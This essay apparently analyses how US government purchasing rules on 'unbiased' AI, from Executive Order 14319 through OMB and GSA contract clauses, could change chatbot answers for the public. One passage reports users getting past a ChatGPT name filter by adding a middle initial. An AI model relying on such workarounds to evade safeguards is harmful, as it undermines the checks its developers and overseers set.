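# How government purchasing conditions on AI models can reach all public users

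## How one model serves government and public customers

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and sell access to the public, businesses and government agencies, often providing the same model to all of them. A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. Most such conditions concern things like price, security or delivery. In July 2025 President Trump added one about the content of models' answers. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows US agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", namely "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

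The order covers purchases only. In the official text on GovInfo, Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace, but must not itself buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Critics doubt that conditions on government purchases can leave the private marketplace unaffected when agencies and the public share a product. *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives the example of a college student who asks ChatGPT about climate change for an assignment. The student is likely to get much the same answers as an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employee who is assessing grant applications, so a change to the model for the employee would also affect the student. Whether it must do so depends on where in the product the company makes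 the change.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose the student and the EPA employee both ask whether the United States should limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Five layers of the product shape the answer each of them gets.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds. Every copy with the same weights is the same model, whichever server it runs on. The first, general stage of training, on an enormous body of text, supplies most of what the model can produce about power plants, emissions and the arguments over regulating them. Only the developer can change the weights. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a customer of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini controls the prompt, the other text sent with it, and the safeguards around each request. The customer does not control the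 weights, the training data or the updates. A government agency that buys ordinary access has the same control as a bank or a university.

Post-training is all the training after that general stage. It shapes tone, refusals and the handling of disputed questions, so it largely determines whether the model recommends an emissions limit, presents the case on each side or declines to discuss the matter. Because post-training alters the weights, its effects reach everyone who uses that model unless the company keeps a separate version, a model with its own weights that it trains and maintains for one customer or group of customers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, considers post-training a separate version more feasible than building two models from the ground up, "although still not trivial".

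Confining a post-training change to one topic may be harder than confining it to one customer. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports experiments in fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, and warns that people who adapt a model to their own field may unknowingly release one with an ideological identity absent from their task. If a company retrained a model to satisfy an agency with its answers on emissions, the same mechanism could shift the model's answers on subjects the contract doesn't mention.

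The system prompt is much easier to confine. The company or the customer places these written instructions before the user's message, and they change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the Claude API, the connection through which organisations build Claude into their own software. The student's app and an agency's software on the API therefore use separate prompts, and a sentence about emissions added to one would not affect the other.

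The developer's rules limit what a customer's instructions can change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of intended behaviour, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules apply to every instance of a model, and no message can override them. Below them are "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from customers who build on the API, and then those from individual users. The root rules mostly prohibit dangerous or illegal conduct. Balance on political questions is a default far down the ranking, and a customer may switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply. Under this design, an agency could get the treatment of power plants it wants by writing a few sentences, without changing the student's ChatGPT. *Who Controls the Conversation?*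 (2026) adds that a tailored model generally remains subject to its developer's foundational constraints.

But a system prompt does not reliably control a model's output. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. Some studies reported fewer unsafe outputs, while others suggested that models follow values their developers built in more reliably than values a user supplies. Part of the explanation may be that, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, the model receives the system prompt, the user's text and any retrieved documents as one undifferentiated sequence. An agency that wants the same kind of answer every time may find a prompt insufficient and press for a change to the model's weights.

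Filters are separate programs that check prompts or answers and block some of them. They are easy to switch on for one customer, but crude. According to the Brennan Center, users discovered in 2024 that ChatGPT refused prompts about certain people, including the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, but replied when they added his middle initial. A filter on "climate change" would similarly miss "global warming" and "greenhouse gases".

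A deployment is one running service built on a model, with its own servers, system prompt, filters and customers. The student uses a consumer deployment. The employee may well use a government edition, which the company sells to agencies. The two deployments can differ in every setting and still run identical weights. A company can also offer different products to different groups. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch in November of Claude Fable 5.2 alongside Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities but is available only to organisations that pass the company's verification. These two products could still share the same weights despite their different names.

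| Layer | Who can change it | Who receives the change | How easily one customer can have its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, from general training | The developer | Everyone on that model | Very hard: it takes a second model |
| Post-training | The developer; some customers, through a fine-tuning service | Everyone on the resulting weights | Possible with a separate version, but effects may spread to other topics |
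| System prompt | Developer, reseller or customer, each for its own part | Users of the product that carries the prompt | Easy, with uneven results |
| Filters | Developer, reseller or customer | Users of the deployment where the filter runs | Easy, but imprecise |
| Deployment | Whoever runs the service | Customers of that service | Easy for settings and access; the weights inside may still be the public ones |

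A shared layer is any part of the product that serves both government and public customers. This usually means the weights, but it also includes a system prompt or filter if the company uses the same one for everyone. Government guidance covers all of these. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) lists training, system prompts, filters, controls for the customer's organisation and changes by resellers among the things agencies may ask a vendor about.

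### The spillover argument

Spillover occurs when a change a company makes to satisfy a government buyer also alters what other users receive. The argument that purchasing conditions can govern public speech this way has five steps.

1. A contract requires certain behaviour from the model. The evidence is the wording of the contract, or of the rule behind it, since a duty to explain how a model works differs from a duty to change its answers. Rozenshtein presses that difference in reply: under the order, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

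2. The company makes the change in a shared layer. Showing this takes dated records of changes to weights, prompts or policies, or a comparison of the government and public deployments on the same test questions. Sceptics answer that the company can use settings instead, and write the requirement into the agency's own system prompt or filter. The company might also change nothing except its marketing, a possibility that the Brennan Center concedes.

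3. The company does so because keeping customers apart costs more, or because the buyer will not accept a separate arrangement. Engineering costs, contract terms and the past choices of companies all bear on this. The reply is that a separate version is affordable. Michigan Public (2025) carried a suggestion of this kind from Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations: companies might release "anti-woke" versions of their chatbots to win federal business.

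4. Public users therefore receive the change. One would have to compare public answers before and after, and then rule out other causes. Here the usual objection is that the company would have changed its model anyway, to please customers, to quiet critics or because its own staff thought the old answers slanted.

5. The condition thus works as a rule on public speech that no legislature passed. No measurement settles this, because it turns on what counts as a rule. Defenders of the conditions reply that the government is only choosing a product, and Rozenshtein accordingly treats the two principles as product specifications.

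Much of the disagreement is about cost. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines the tendency of companies to apply European Union rules to products they sell elsewhere. According to the paper, a company that has already built a compliant product will offer it to all customers if doing so costs less than maintaining a second, non-compliant version. Separate versions cost most when they require "early forking", a change to a fundamental feature early in development, after which the company has to run two technical systems in parallel.

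For language models, this suggests that the content of the condition matters a good deal. If a demand concerned general training data, the developer would have to train a separate model to limit the change to government customers. A demand about how the model words its answers on power plants can be met later, in post-training or in a prompt, and should cost less to limit to the government version. The European comparison also makes the spillover argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because EU law binds every seller in a very large market, while the US government is one customer, however big. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves expected a weaker effect for various government applications of AI, where markets tend to be more regional.

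It is also hard to prove that government purchasing conditions caused a change in the public model. A company has most reason to give everyone a change that public users would welcome or not notice, but it might have made a welcome change without any contract. A change that users would dislike is stronger evidence of government influence, but the company has good reason to limit such a change to the government edition.

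### Three routes to the public

Purchasing conditions reach public users most directly when government and public customers use a model with the same weights. If a company retrains its model so that agencies will buy it, then releases that model to everybody, a student who asks about power plants gets a different answer from the day of the release. Outsiders can test for this fairly well by asking the old and new models the same questions through the API, where the consumer app's system prompt does not affect the answers.

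Purchasing conditions can also reach public users more slowly, through shared policies and tests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's *Model Spec* as the guide to behaviour across both ChatGPT and the API, and present tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy and for summary "cards" on the model, system or data, and Vought notes that these documents typically come from the original developer. If a company rewrites a paragraph on political balance, or adds a bias test, so that its documents satisfy a contracting officer, it will then train later models to follow the new paragraph or run the new test on them. This could happen even if the agency had a separate version of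 the model, because the company might hold both versions to the same document.

Companies can write exceptions. Askell and Carlsmith limit their document to mainline, general-access Claude models and say that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI has also promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. That would rule out adding an agency's slant to the student's system prompt, but it would not prevent the company from revising its idea of objectivity, in good faith or otherwise, until it matched what agencies wanted.

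A company can make changes in advance to avoid trouble, even if no contract term requires them. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) quotes a former official who read the truth-seeking principle alongside a White House plan to strike misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from a federal AI risk framework. The official thought the two together seemed to suggest "proactive removal" of such material from training data. The Brennan Center imagines a chatbot answer that offends the administration and goes viral, and argues that the cost of litigation and the administration's history of retaliation may be enough to make companies comply. A similar worry arose in 2026 about a plan for federal review of new models before release. Lawfare reported that critics feared a voluntary system could become licensing in practice.

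The option of complying through settings doesn't rule out this route, because the company is guessing what officials want and has no stated requirement to meet. This also makes the route very hard to document. A company that softened its climate answers out of fear would leave much the same evidence as one that did so out of conviction, unless internal records or former staff revealed the motive.

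### A change in answers and a rule about speech

The spillover argument makes a factual claim, that a government contract changes answers for everyone, and a normative claim, that such a change amounts to regulation of public speech and deserves the same scrutiny. Evidence for the factual claim does not automatically support the normative one. If an agency insisted on fewer invented citations and the company fixed the fault for all its customers, the contract would have changed the public's answers, but hardly anyone would call that censorship. A new slant in answers about emissions limits would be more open to that charge, because citizens disagree about those limits on political grounds and the government is a party to the dispute.

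People who write about procurement also use "regulation" in more than one sense. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) describes the American approach as "regulation by contract" and judges it flexible but profoundly inadequate. That criticism concerns military AI and could hold even if the answers civilians get from AI models never changed. In March 2026 Axios observed that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's notice to clients, calls the budget office's guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point, because the world's largest purchaser can affect how companies develop their products.

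Influence over an industry is enough for "regulation" in that loose sense, but a free-speech objection requires pressure on what the company says outside the contract. As Rozenshtein describes the argument, purchasing standards coerce a developer into altering its commercial product if it cannot feasibly maintain separate models for the government and the public. He finds the objection weak because companies can avoid this through either separate fine-tuned versions or simple disclosure. The legal question therefore depends partly on whether maintaining separate models is technically feasible.

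There is also a political objection that does not depend on constitutional law. A statute about what chatbots may tell the public on emissions would go through open debate, and people could challenge it in court, whereas the student may never learn that a contract term shaped an answer. However, a company can turn the contract down, and the student can use a different company's model. Those options offer very little reassurance if every leading supplier wants the same contracts and makes the same change, but rather more if even one refuses.

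## The 2025 executive order and the budget office's memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to carry it out in a memo dated 11 December. The first step of the spillover argument depends on the wording of these two documents, because a vendor that only has to disclose information has little reason to retrain its model. Both documents give vendors considerable room to comply through disclosure, but both also include terms on how a model should behave.

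### What the order requires

In section 3 of the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump tells agency heads to "procure only those LLMs [large language models] developed in accordance with" the two Unbiased AI Principles. The condition applies to the model an agency buys, and the order has no rule about the other models a company sells. But "developed" refers to how the company made the model, so an agency that read it strictly could object to a model's training even if a system prompt had corrected the answers.

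The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan and bars them from slanting their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

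This last exception is the basis for compliance by disclosure. Section 4 instructs OMB to let vendors comply this way and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A developer could therefore build in a contested view, for example on affirmative action, and still sell to an agency if it documented the view. This option applies only to the neutrality principle. If a model gave false figures for power plant emissions, publishing its system prompt would not make it comply with the truth-seeking principle.

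Trump gives three incidents as reasons for the order. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no company, but WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government* describes an image tool that Google released in February 2024, then withdrew and fixed after it drew the Founding Fathers as Black, Asian and Native American men. Google attributed the errors to overcompensating for image models' tendency to favour lighter-skinned people. Marc Andreessen, an investor who advises Trump, called them "100% intentional". Trump's account in the order is closer to Andreessen's, and the difference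 matters because the rule for developers covers only judgments they encode intentionally.

The order's opening section also defines DEI broadly. The definition includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on those grounds, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A model has to incorporate a concept in some sense to explain it to a student, so a strict official could find a violation in an ordinary reference answer, while a lenient one could limit "incorporation" to answers that assume the concept is correct.

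In the same section, Trump says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. This statement sets no limit on agencies, which do not have to check whether a contract term would alter a commercial product, or accept a separate version if it would. The section also opens with AI's role in how "Americans of all ages" learn and get information, and they are a much wider group than federal employees.

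Each contract must also require the vendor to pay decommissioning costs, the expense of taking the model out of service, if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. The order does not cap these costs or define them further. The charge makes a dispute with an agency riskier for the vendor, but it does not in itself favour a change to the shared model, because the vendor can avoid it by correcting the agency's own deployment in time.

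However, Trump told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude to take different approaches. Those instructions bind OMB, but companies can't enforce them, because section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can assert against the government in court. A vendor that found an agency's terms too prescriptive would need some other legal ground to challenge them, such as the constitutional objections.

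The national security exception is similarly open-ended. OMB must make exceptions "as appropriate" for language models in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence and military operations. The exception covers particular systems and does not exempt the whole Pentagon. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave its buyers contract templates for both principles in October 2026.

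### The administration's case

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, argues largely from the government's position as a buyer. It says that ideological bias distorts outputs, undermines historical and scientific accuracy and erodes trust, so the government should protect the integrity of the information and services it provides to Americans. If a benefits office uses a model to help answer letters, the model's errors and slants become part of a public service. The office can reasonably specify a product without them, and the argument for doing so doesn't depend on changing the chatbots people use privately.

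Officials also gave a wider reason for the purchasing rule. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, tied it to the conditions under which "all Americans" would adopt AI and benefit from it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) reports that Trump, announcing the policy, said "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". These remarks suggest that officials hoped to change models for everyone, but politicians often say that a narrow measure will benefit the whole public, and neither remark is a contract term.

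David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, credited the conservative strategist Chris Rufo with helping to define "woke" for the order. Rufo replied, as WCCB Charlotte reported, that he had also helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems". Developers use such documents to train models for all customers, so rewriting them would eventually affect public users. But the order mentions such specifications only as something a vendor may disclose.

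The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released the day the order was signed, describes a broader condition than the order does. It recommends that the government contract only with developers who ensure that "their systems" are objective. Taken literally, this would let an agency reject a company because of its consumer chatbot, even if the company offered the agency a separate, neutral model. Under the order, by contrast, an agency judges the model it is buying. In Nextgov/FCW's report, Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the plan's wording on the grounds that the government cannot bar developers from offering other users services that convey other ideas. The order meets much of that objection because it leaves companies free to keep a separate version for other users.

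Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, defended the order in WCCB Charlotte's story as "pretty light touch". He said it does not even prohibit an ideological agenda and only requires developers to disclose one. He is right that the order makes an exception for disclosed judgments. He also said that nothing in the order specifies what companies must or cannot produce, which is harder to reconcile with the text. The order does not list banned answers, but its "shall be truthful" requirement and its ban on manipulating responses in favour of DEI both govern output.

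### The spillover argument and other early criticism

The Brennan Center published its version of the spillover argument on 1 August 2025, nine days after the signing and four months before the memo. Before giving its example of the student and the EPA employee, it lists ways a company might comply. The company could filter out sensitive subjects. It could instruct the model to deny the effects of climate change, or to treat chosen sources, such as Trump's executive orders or the conservative policy plan Project 2025, as authoritative. It could also train the model on articles and posts that deny climate science. The Brennan Center considers such steering more worrying than filters because the answers would sound objective and users would not know that anyone had engineered them. It concludes that these changes will also affect consumer applications.

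That conclusion is sound for retraining a shared model. It holds for the other methods only if the company gives everybody the same filter or instruction, and the analysis gives no reason to expect this.

The Brennan Center's concession that companies might change only their messaging is significant, because the order's instructions on latitude give them "wiggle room" to do that. OpenAI's first response fit this possibility. The day after the signing, it said its existing work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order. If that was true, the contract did not require any change to the answers the student got from ChatGPT.

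The centre thinks fear of retaliation may secure compliance anyway. It cites Trump's threat to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after he fell out with Elon Musk, and Amazon's 2019 lawsuit alleging that he improperly steered a $10 billion Pentagon contract to Microsoft. These cases give contractors some reason to fear reprisals, but they are weak evidence that threats succeed, because Trump backed away from the SpaceX threat and Amazon later got part of a new Pentagon contract.

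Other critics focused on who would decide what counts as neutral. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025). In Route Fifty's report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a centre for technological responsibility at Brown University, argued that the ambiguity gives the administration control over what models produce.

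Brookings gives an example of what an official might regard as bias. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey took the ranking as a sign that the chatbots disregarded objective historical facts. He was a state official and his complaint didn't involve a purchase, but a federal contracting officer who shared his idea of objectivity could make the same complaint under the truth-seeking principle.

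Several critics expected the order to put pressure on the whole industry. Democratic Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to six AI companies, warning of "significant financial incentives" to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration, according to his office's *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"* (2025). Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, said in a WCCB Charlotte story that companies would censor themselves to keep receiving federal money. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics was more measured, saying in FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan* that federal purchasing can put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms that depend more on government buyers. By the same reasoning, losing a contract would matter less to a developer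 with a large consumer business.

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the same report that if the policy succeeds in shaping American models, their makers will lose foreign customers who do not want a product that reflects another government's whims. That risk also gives developers with many users abroad a commercial reason to prevent spillover by confining unpopular changes to their government editions.

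The former federal AI official whom Route Fifty interviewed thought the order might lead to "different classes of models" with divergent outputs, one compliant with the order for agencies and another for the public. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm such a split. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the public cannot see what "government versions" companies may have supplied, or the results of any tests that agencies ran on them.

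### The memo, layer by layer

The memo, numbered M-26-04, is much drier than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* observed that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the guidance reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts. Vought dropped the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle. The order remains in force with its original wording, so the omission changes the memo's tone more than it changes the rule.

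The memo covers any language model an agency procures, however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the requirements by selling a government edition or a fine-tuned model, or by building the model into another product. The memo does not cover copies of the model that the vendor sells to others, and Vought expressly excludes agencies' regulation of AI outside government. He also exempts models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

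Agencies must request four kinds of material from every vendor: a use policy, summary cards, user resources and a way to give feedback. They may request more if their planned use of the model calls for it. Vendors could supply nearly all of this without changing the public model.

| What the agency asks for | Required or optional request | Could a vendor comply without changing the public model? |
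|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Required | Yes, usually with the document it already has |
| Model, system or data card | Required | Yes, by describing the model as it is |
| User guides and a feedback channel | Required | Yes |
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | Optional | Yes, if the agency accepts the description |
| System prompts and types of filtered output | Optional | Yes, and the government edition can have its own |
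| Results of bias tests | Optional | Yes, though a poor result is a reason to retrain |
| Changes made to comply with other governments' rules | Optional | Yes, by reporting them |
| Tools for the customer to add instructions | Optional | Yes, because the instructions affect only that customer |
| Correction of noncompliant behaviour | When the agency identifies a case | Often, through settings or a separate version |

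Vought sets no minimum level of detail for the required documents. He notes that cards often summarise training, risks and test scores, and that a vendor rarely produces all three types of card. Hickok objects that vendors could therefore submit generic answers, and cites xAI, whose card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". The lack of a minimum makes it harder for agencies to scrutinise their models. It also weakens the spillover argument, because a company that can comply with a thin document has no need to change what public users read.

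The optional requests are more detailed. An agency can ask what the system prompt tells the model to do when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation, which is where most political disputes arise. It can also ask for the vendor's bias evaluations and methods, including tests that use "prompt pairs" (matched questions on political topics whose answers the tester compares). These would show the agency how the model handles, for example, a request for arguments for and against an emissions limit. But the request is for existing results, and the memo sets no passing score.

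Agencies may also ask about any modification a vendor made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. The wording covers the European Union and China and, read literally, California. Vought thus allows for the possibility of spillover in the other direction, with other governments' demands shaping products that US agencies buy. The vendor only has to disclose the change, but an agency might then prefer a competitor that had made none.

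The item on customer controls is the strongest support for the view that settings are enough. It describes "customizable system instructions that are additive to a base model's system prompts" or filters. Vought does not say that added instructions make a slanted model compliant, but he tells agencies to assess a vendor's risk management at the level of the model, the system or the application, as appropriate. A vendor could fairly cite that sentence to support a fix at the application level.

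Agencies often get language models through resellers or as part of a larger product. Vought acknowledges that direct changes to the product then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A reseller acting alone can therefore change only the agency's service.

### From disclosure to correction

The law firm Crowell & Moring emphasises in its notice to clients that the guidance bans no particular model and only requires agencies to demand information. That is true of the document requests, but two further provisions can give a vendor reason to change its model. One is a footnote in which Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, if they announced this in the solicitation. A bias score could then help decide who wins a contract, which would give a vendor with a poor score a reason to improve its model before bidding.

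Under the other provision, which covers breach, agencies should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct an identified case of noncompliance. According to Crowell & Moring, failure on a material requirement could also lead to suspension from federal contracting or to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money by false statements. Promising neutrality therefore exposes a vendor to a risk that merely supplying a card would not.

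The Energy Department's letter of 8 May 2026 implementing Vought's memo goes well beyond requests for documents. Its contract clause requires that a system's default responses not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, and if the department identifies a material instance of systematic bias, the contractor must promptly correct it at no additional cost, with steps "including model or configuration adjustments". For repeated inaccuracies, the clause lists additional training or tuning among the possible remedies.

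The department's rule on default responses is stricter than the order in one respect. The order allows ideological judgments that users can readily find out about, whereas the rule allows them only when a user explicitly requests them. A company that openly published a slanted specification might therefore comply with the order and still breach the contract.

The phrase "model or configuration adjustments" still lets the contractor choose the method, and the clause applies to systems it provides under that contract. The contractor could rewrite the department's system prompt if that worked. Because it cannot bill for the correction, it has an incentive to try the cheapest remedy first. If a bias persists despite new instructions, the contractor might retrain the shared model for everybody, since that may cost less than maintaining two models.

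The clause also requires advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings that are likely to affect neutrality. If the department's version has the same weights as the public product, officials will learn of some changes to the public model before its users do. They can then complain while the company can still alter its plans, though notice gives them no veto.

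The Energy Department's clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate its sites. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, wrote its own clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

### Deadlines and expiry

OMB's guidance was due by 20 November 2025, 120 days after the order, and came three weeks late. Solicitations issued after 11 December 2025 had to include requirements on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which had to include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

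The requirements are looser for existing contracts, which agencies should modify "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, because most of the leading developers already had contracts. OpenAI's one-dollar agreement ran until August 2026, and xAI had signed for 18 months in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency. Such vendors could continue under their old terms for months. A change in their public models during that period is poor evidence of a contractual duty, though a company might have acted early to prepare for a renewal.

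Enforcement was also slow to start. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that was not truth-seeking would be "pretty harsh". Two weeks after the March deadline, Hickok found that the administration had imposed no such penalties, even though civil society groups had complained that Grok violated the order. A company seeing this might reasonably conclude that it did not need to change its model, or that its standing with the administration was what mattered.

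The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, and a neutrality clause in a signed contract will normally bind the vendor for as long as the contract runs.

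## The General Services Administration's contract clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts from which other federal agencies can order. Its best-known programme, the Multiple Award Schedule, works like a catalogue of commercial products and services, with terms already agreed between GSA and the vendors. If the EPA wants a chatbot for the employee who assesses grant applications, it can order one under such a contract, and GSA's terms apply to the order. In 2026 GSA wrote an AI clause, 552.239-7001, for these contracts. According to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), it would apply to all the schedule and governmentwide contracts GSA oversees.

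A clause used this widely puts more pressure on a vendor than one department's rule, because breaking it risks sales to many agencies at once. The clause could also make confining a change to government customers cheaper. If all those agencies accept the same terms, a vendor can build one government edition and spread the cost over their orders.

GSA published a first draft of the clause on 6 March, a revision on 17 June and a final text in late September, which became mandatory for new solicitations on 19 October. All three versions stem from the 2025 executive order and Vought's memo, but they differ considerably in what they require of a model and its developer.

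| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the Unbiased AI Principles | Ensure the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Ban on intentional ideological judgments | Yes, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Yes, without DEI but with a list of methods | Removed |
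| Government's own tests | At any time; GSA may keep its questions secret | At any time; GSA must reveal its methods if it acts on a finding of bias | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

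### Development and testing in the March draft

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a contractor to make commercial efforts to ensure that its system "is developed and monitored" in line with the two principles. The word "developed" creates the same difficulty as in the executive order, because an official could object to how a company trained its model even after a new system prompt had corrected the answers the agency received.

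Other terms in the draft applied only to the government's own service. GSA barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into "Data Outputs", which it defined as material the system generates in performing the contract. That definition covers the answer the EPA employee gets but not the one the student gets from ChatGPT. GSA also reserved the right to use its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to test a system "as deployed and configured for government users". A vendor could pass those tests by adding a system prompt or filter to the government edition, without changing the student's answers.

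Vendors would probably have paid more attention to the tests than to the wording on development. Officials could run the tests automatically at any time and suspend a system that did badly. They had no comparable way to inspect how a company had chosen its training data, although they could request existing documents about it.

GSA's draft left out the order's exception for ideological judgments that a user asks for or can readily find out about. A developer that had built a contested view into its model would therefore have had to keep that view out of the model's answers to the government, even if it published the view openly elsewhere. The draft also let an agency and a vendor revise the terms on intellectual property, privacy, data formats and model updates for a particular purchase, but not the neutrality terms.

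The clause also required contractors to evaluate their systems regularly against verified factual sources without using Data Outputs, so they would have had to test answers the model gave outside the contract, such as in their own trials. If a contractor found a wrong figure for power plant emissions in such a trial, it would most likely correct the shared model, and the student would get the right figure too, a kind of spillover that very few people would object to.

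### Refusals and retraining

The March draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred a system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies. GSA added that this ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. GSA released the draft during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of Claude.

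Four civil liberties groups called these terms contradictory in a joint letter of 3 April 2026. The signatories were the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They expected vendors to end up supplying outputs regardless of the risk, without knowing how to meet the obligation technically. They also worried that the "eyes off" rules, which limited human review of government data, might keep a company from noticing that its system had malfunctioned.

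Whether the terms contradict each other depends on why the model refuses. If a filter or usage policy blocks the EPA employee's question, the company can switch off the filter for that customer or grant an exception to the policy. But post-training also teaches models to refuse, and a company may be unable to remove that behaviour reliably without changing the weights. The terms would be consistent if the ban covered only filters, prompts and policies, but GSA did not write that down, so a vendor whose model refused because of its training could not have been sure whether it was in breach.

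The disclaimer on retraining protected public users, because it meant that an agency could not use the refusal ban to demand a change to a shared model. But GSA attached the disclaimer only to the refusal ban. A vendor whose model failed a test for ideological bias had no similar assurance that it could leave the model's weights unchanged.

### Models reserved for the government

The March draft gave the government ownership of any model that a vendor fine-tuned or otherwise customised specifically for it under a contract, while the vendor kept ownership of the underlying model. The vendor had to treat the custom model as confidential, could not use it for anyone else without written permission, and had to delete it when the contract ended unless the government directed otherwise.

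This rule would have entirely prevented one kind of spillover. If the EPA had paid a developer to fine-tune a model to reflect the agency's views on emissions limits, the developer could not have put that model into ChatGPT. GSA's motive seems to have been confidentiality, since the surrounding terms deal with government data, but the rule would also have protected the student.

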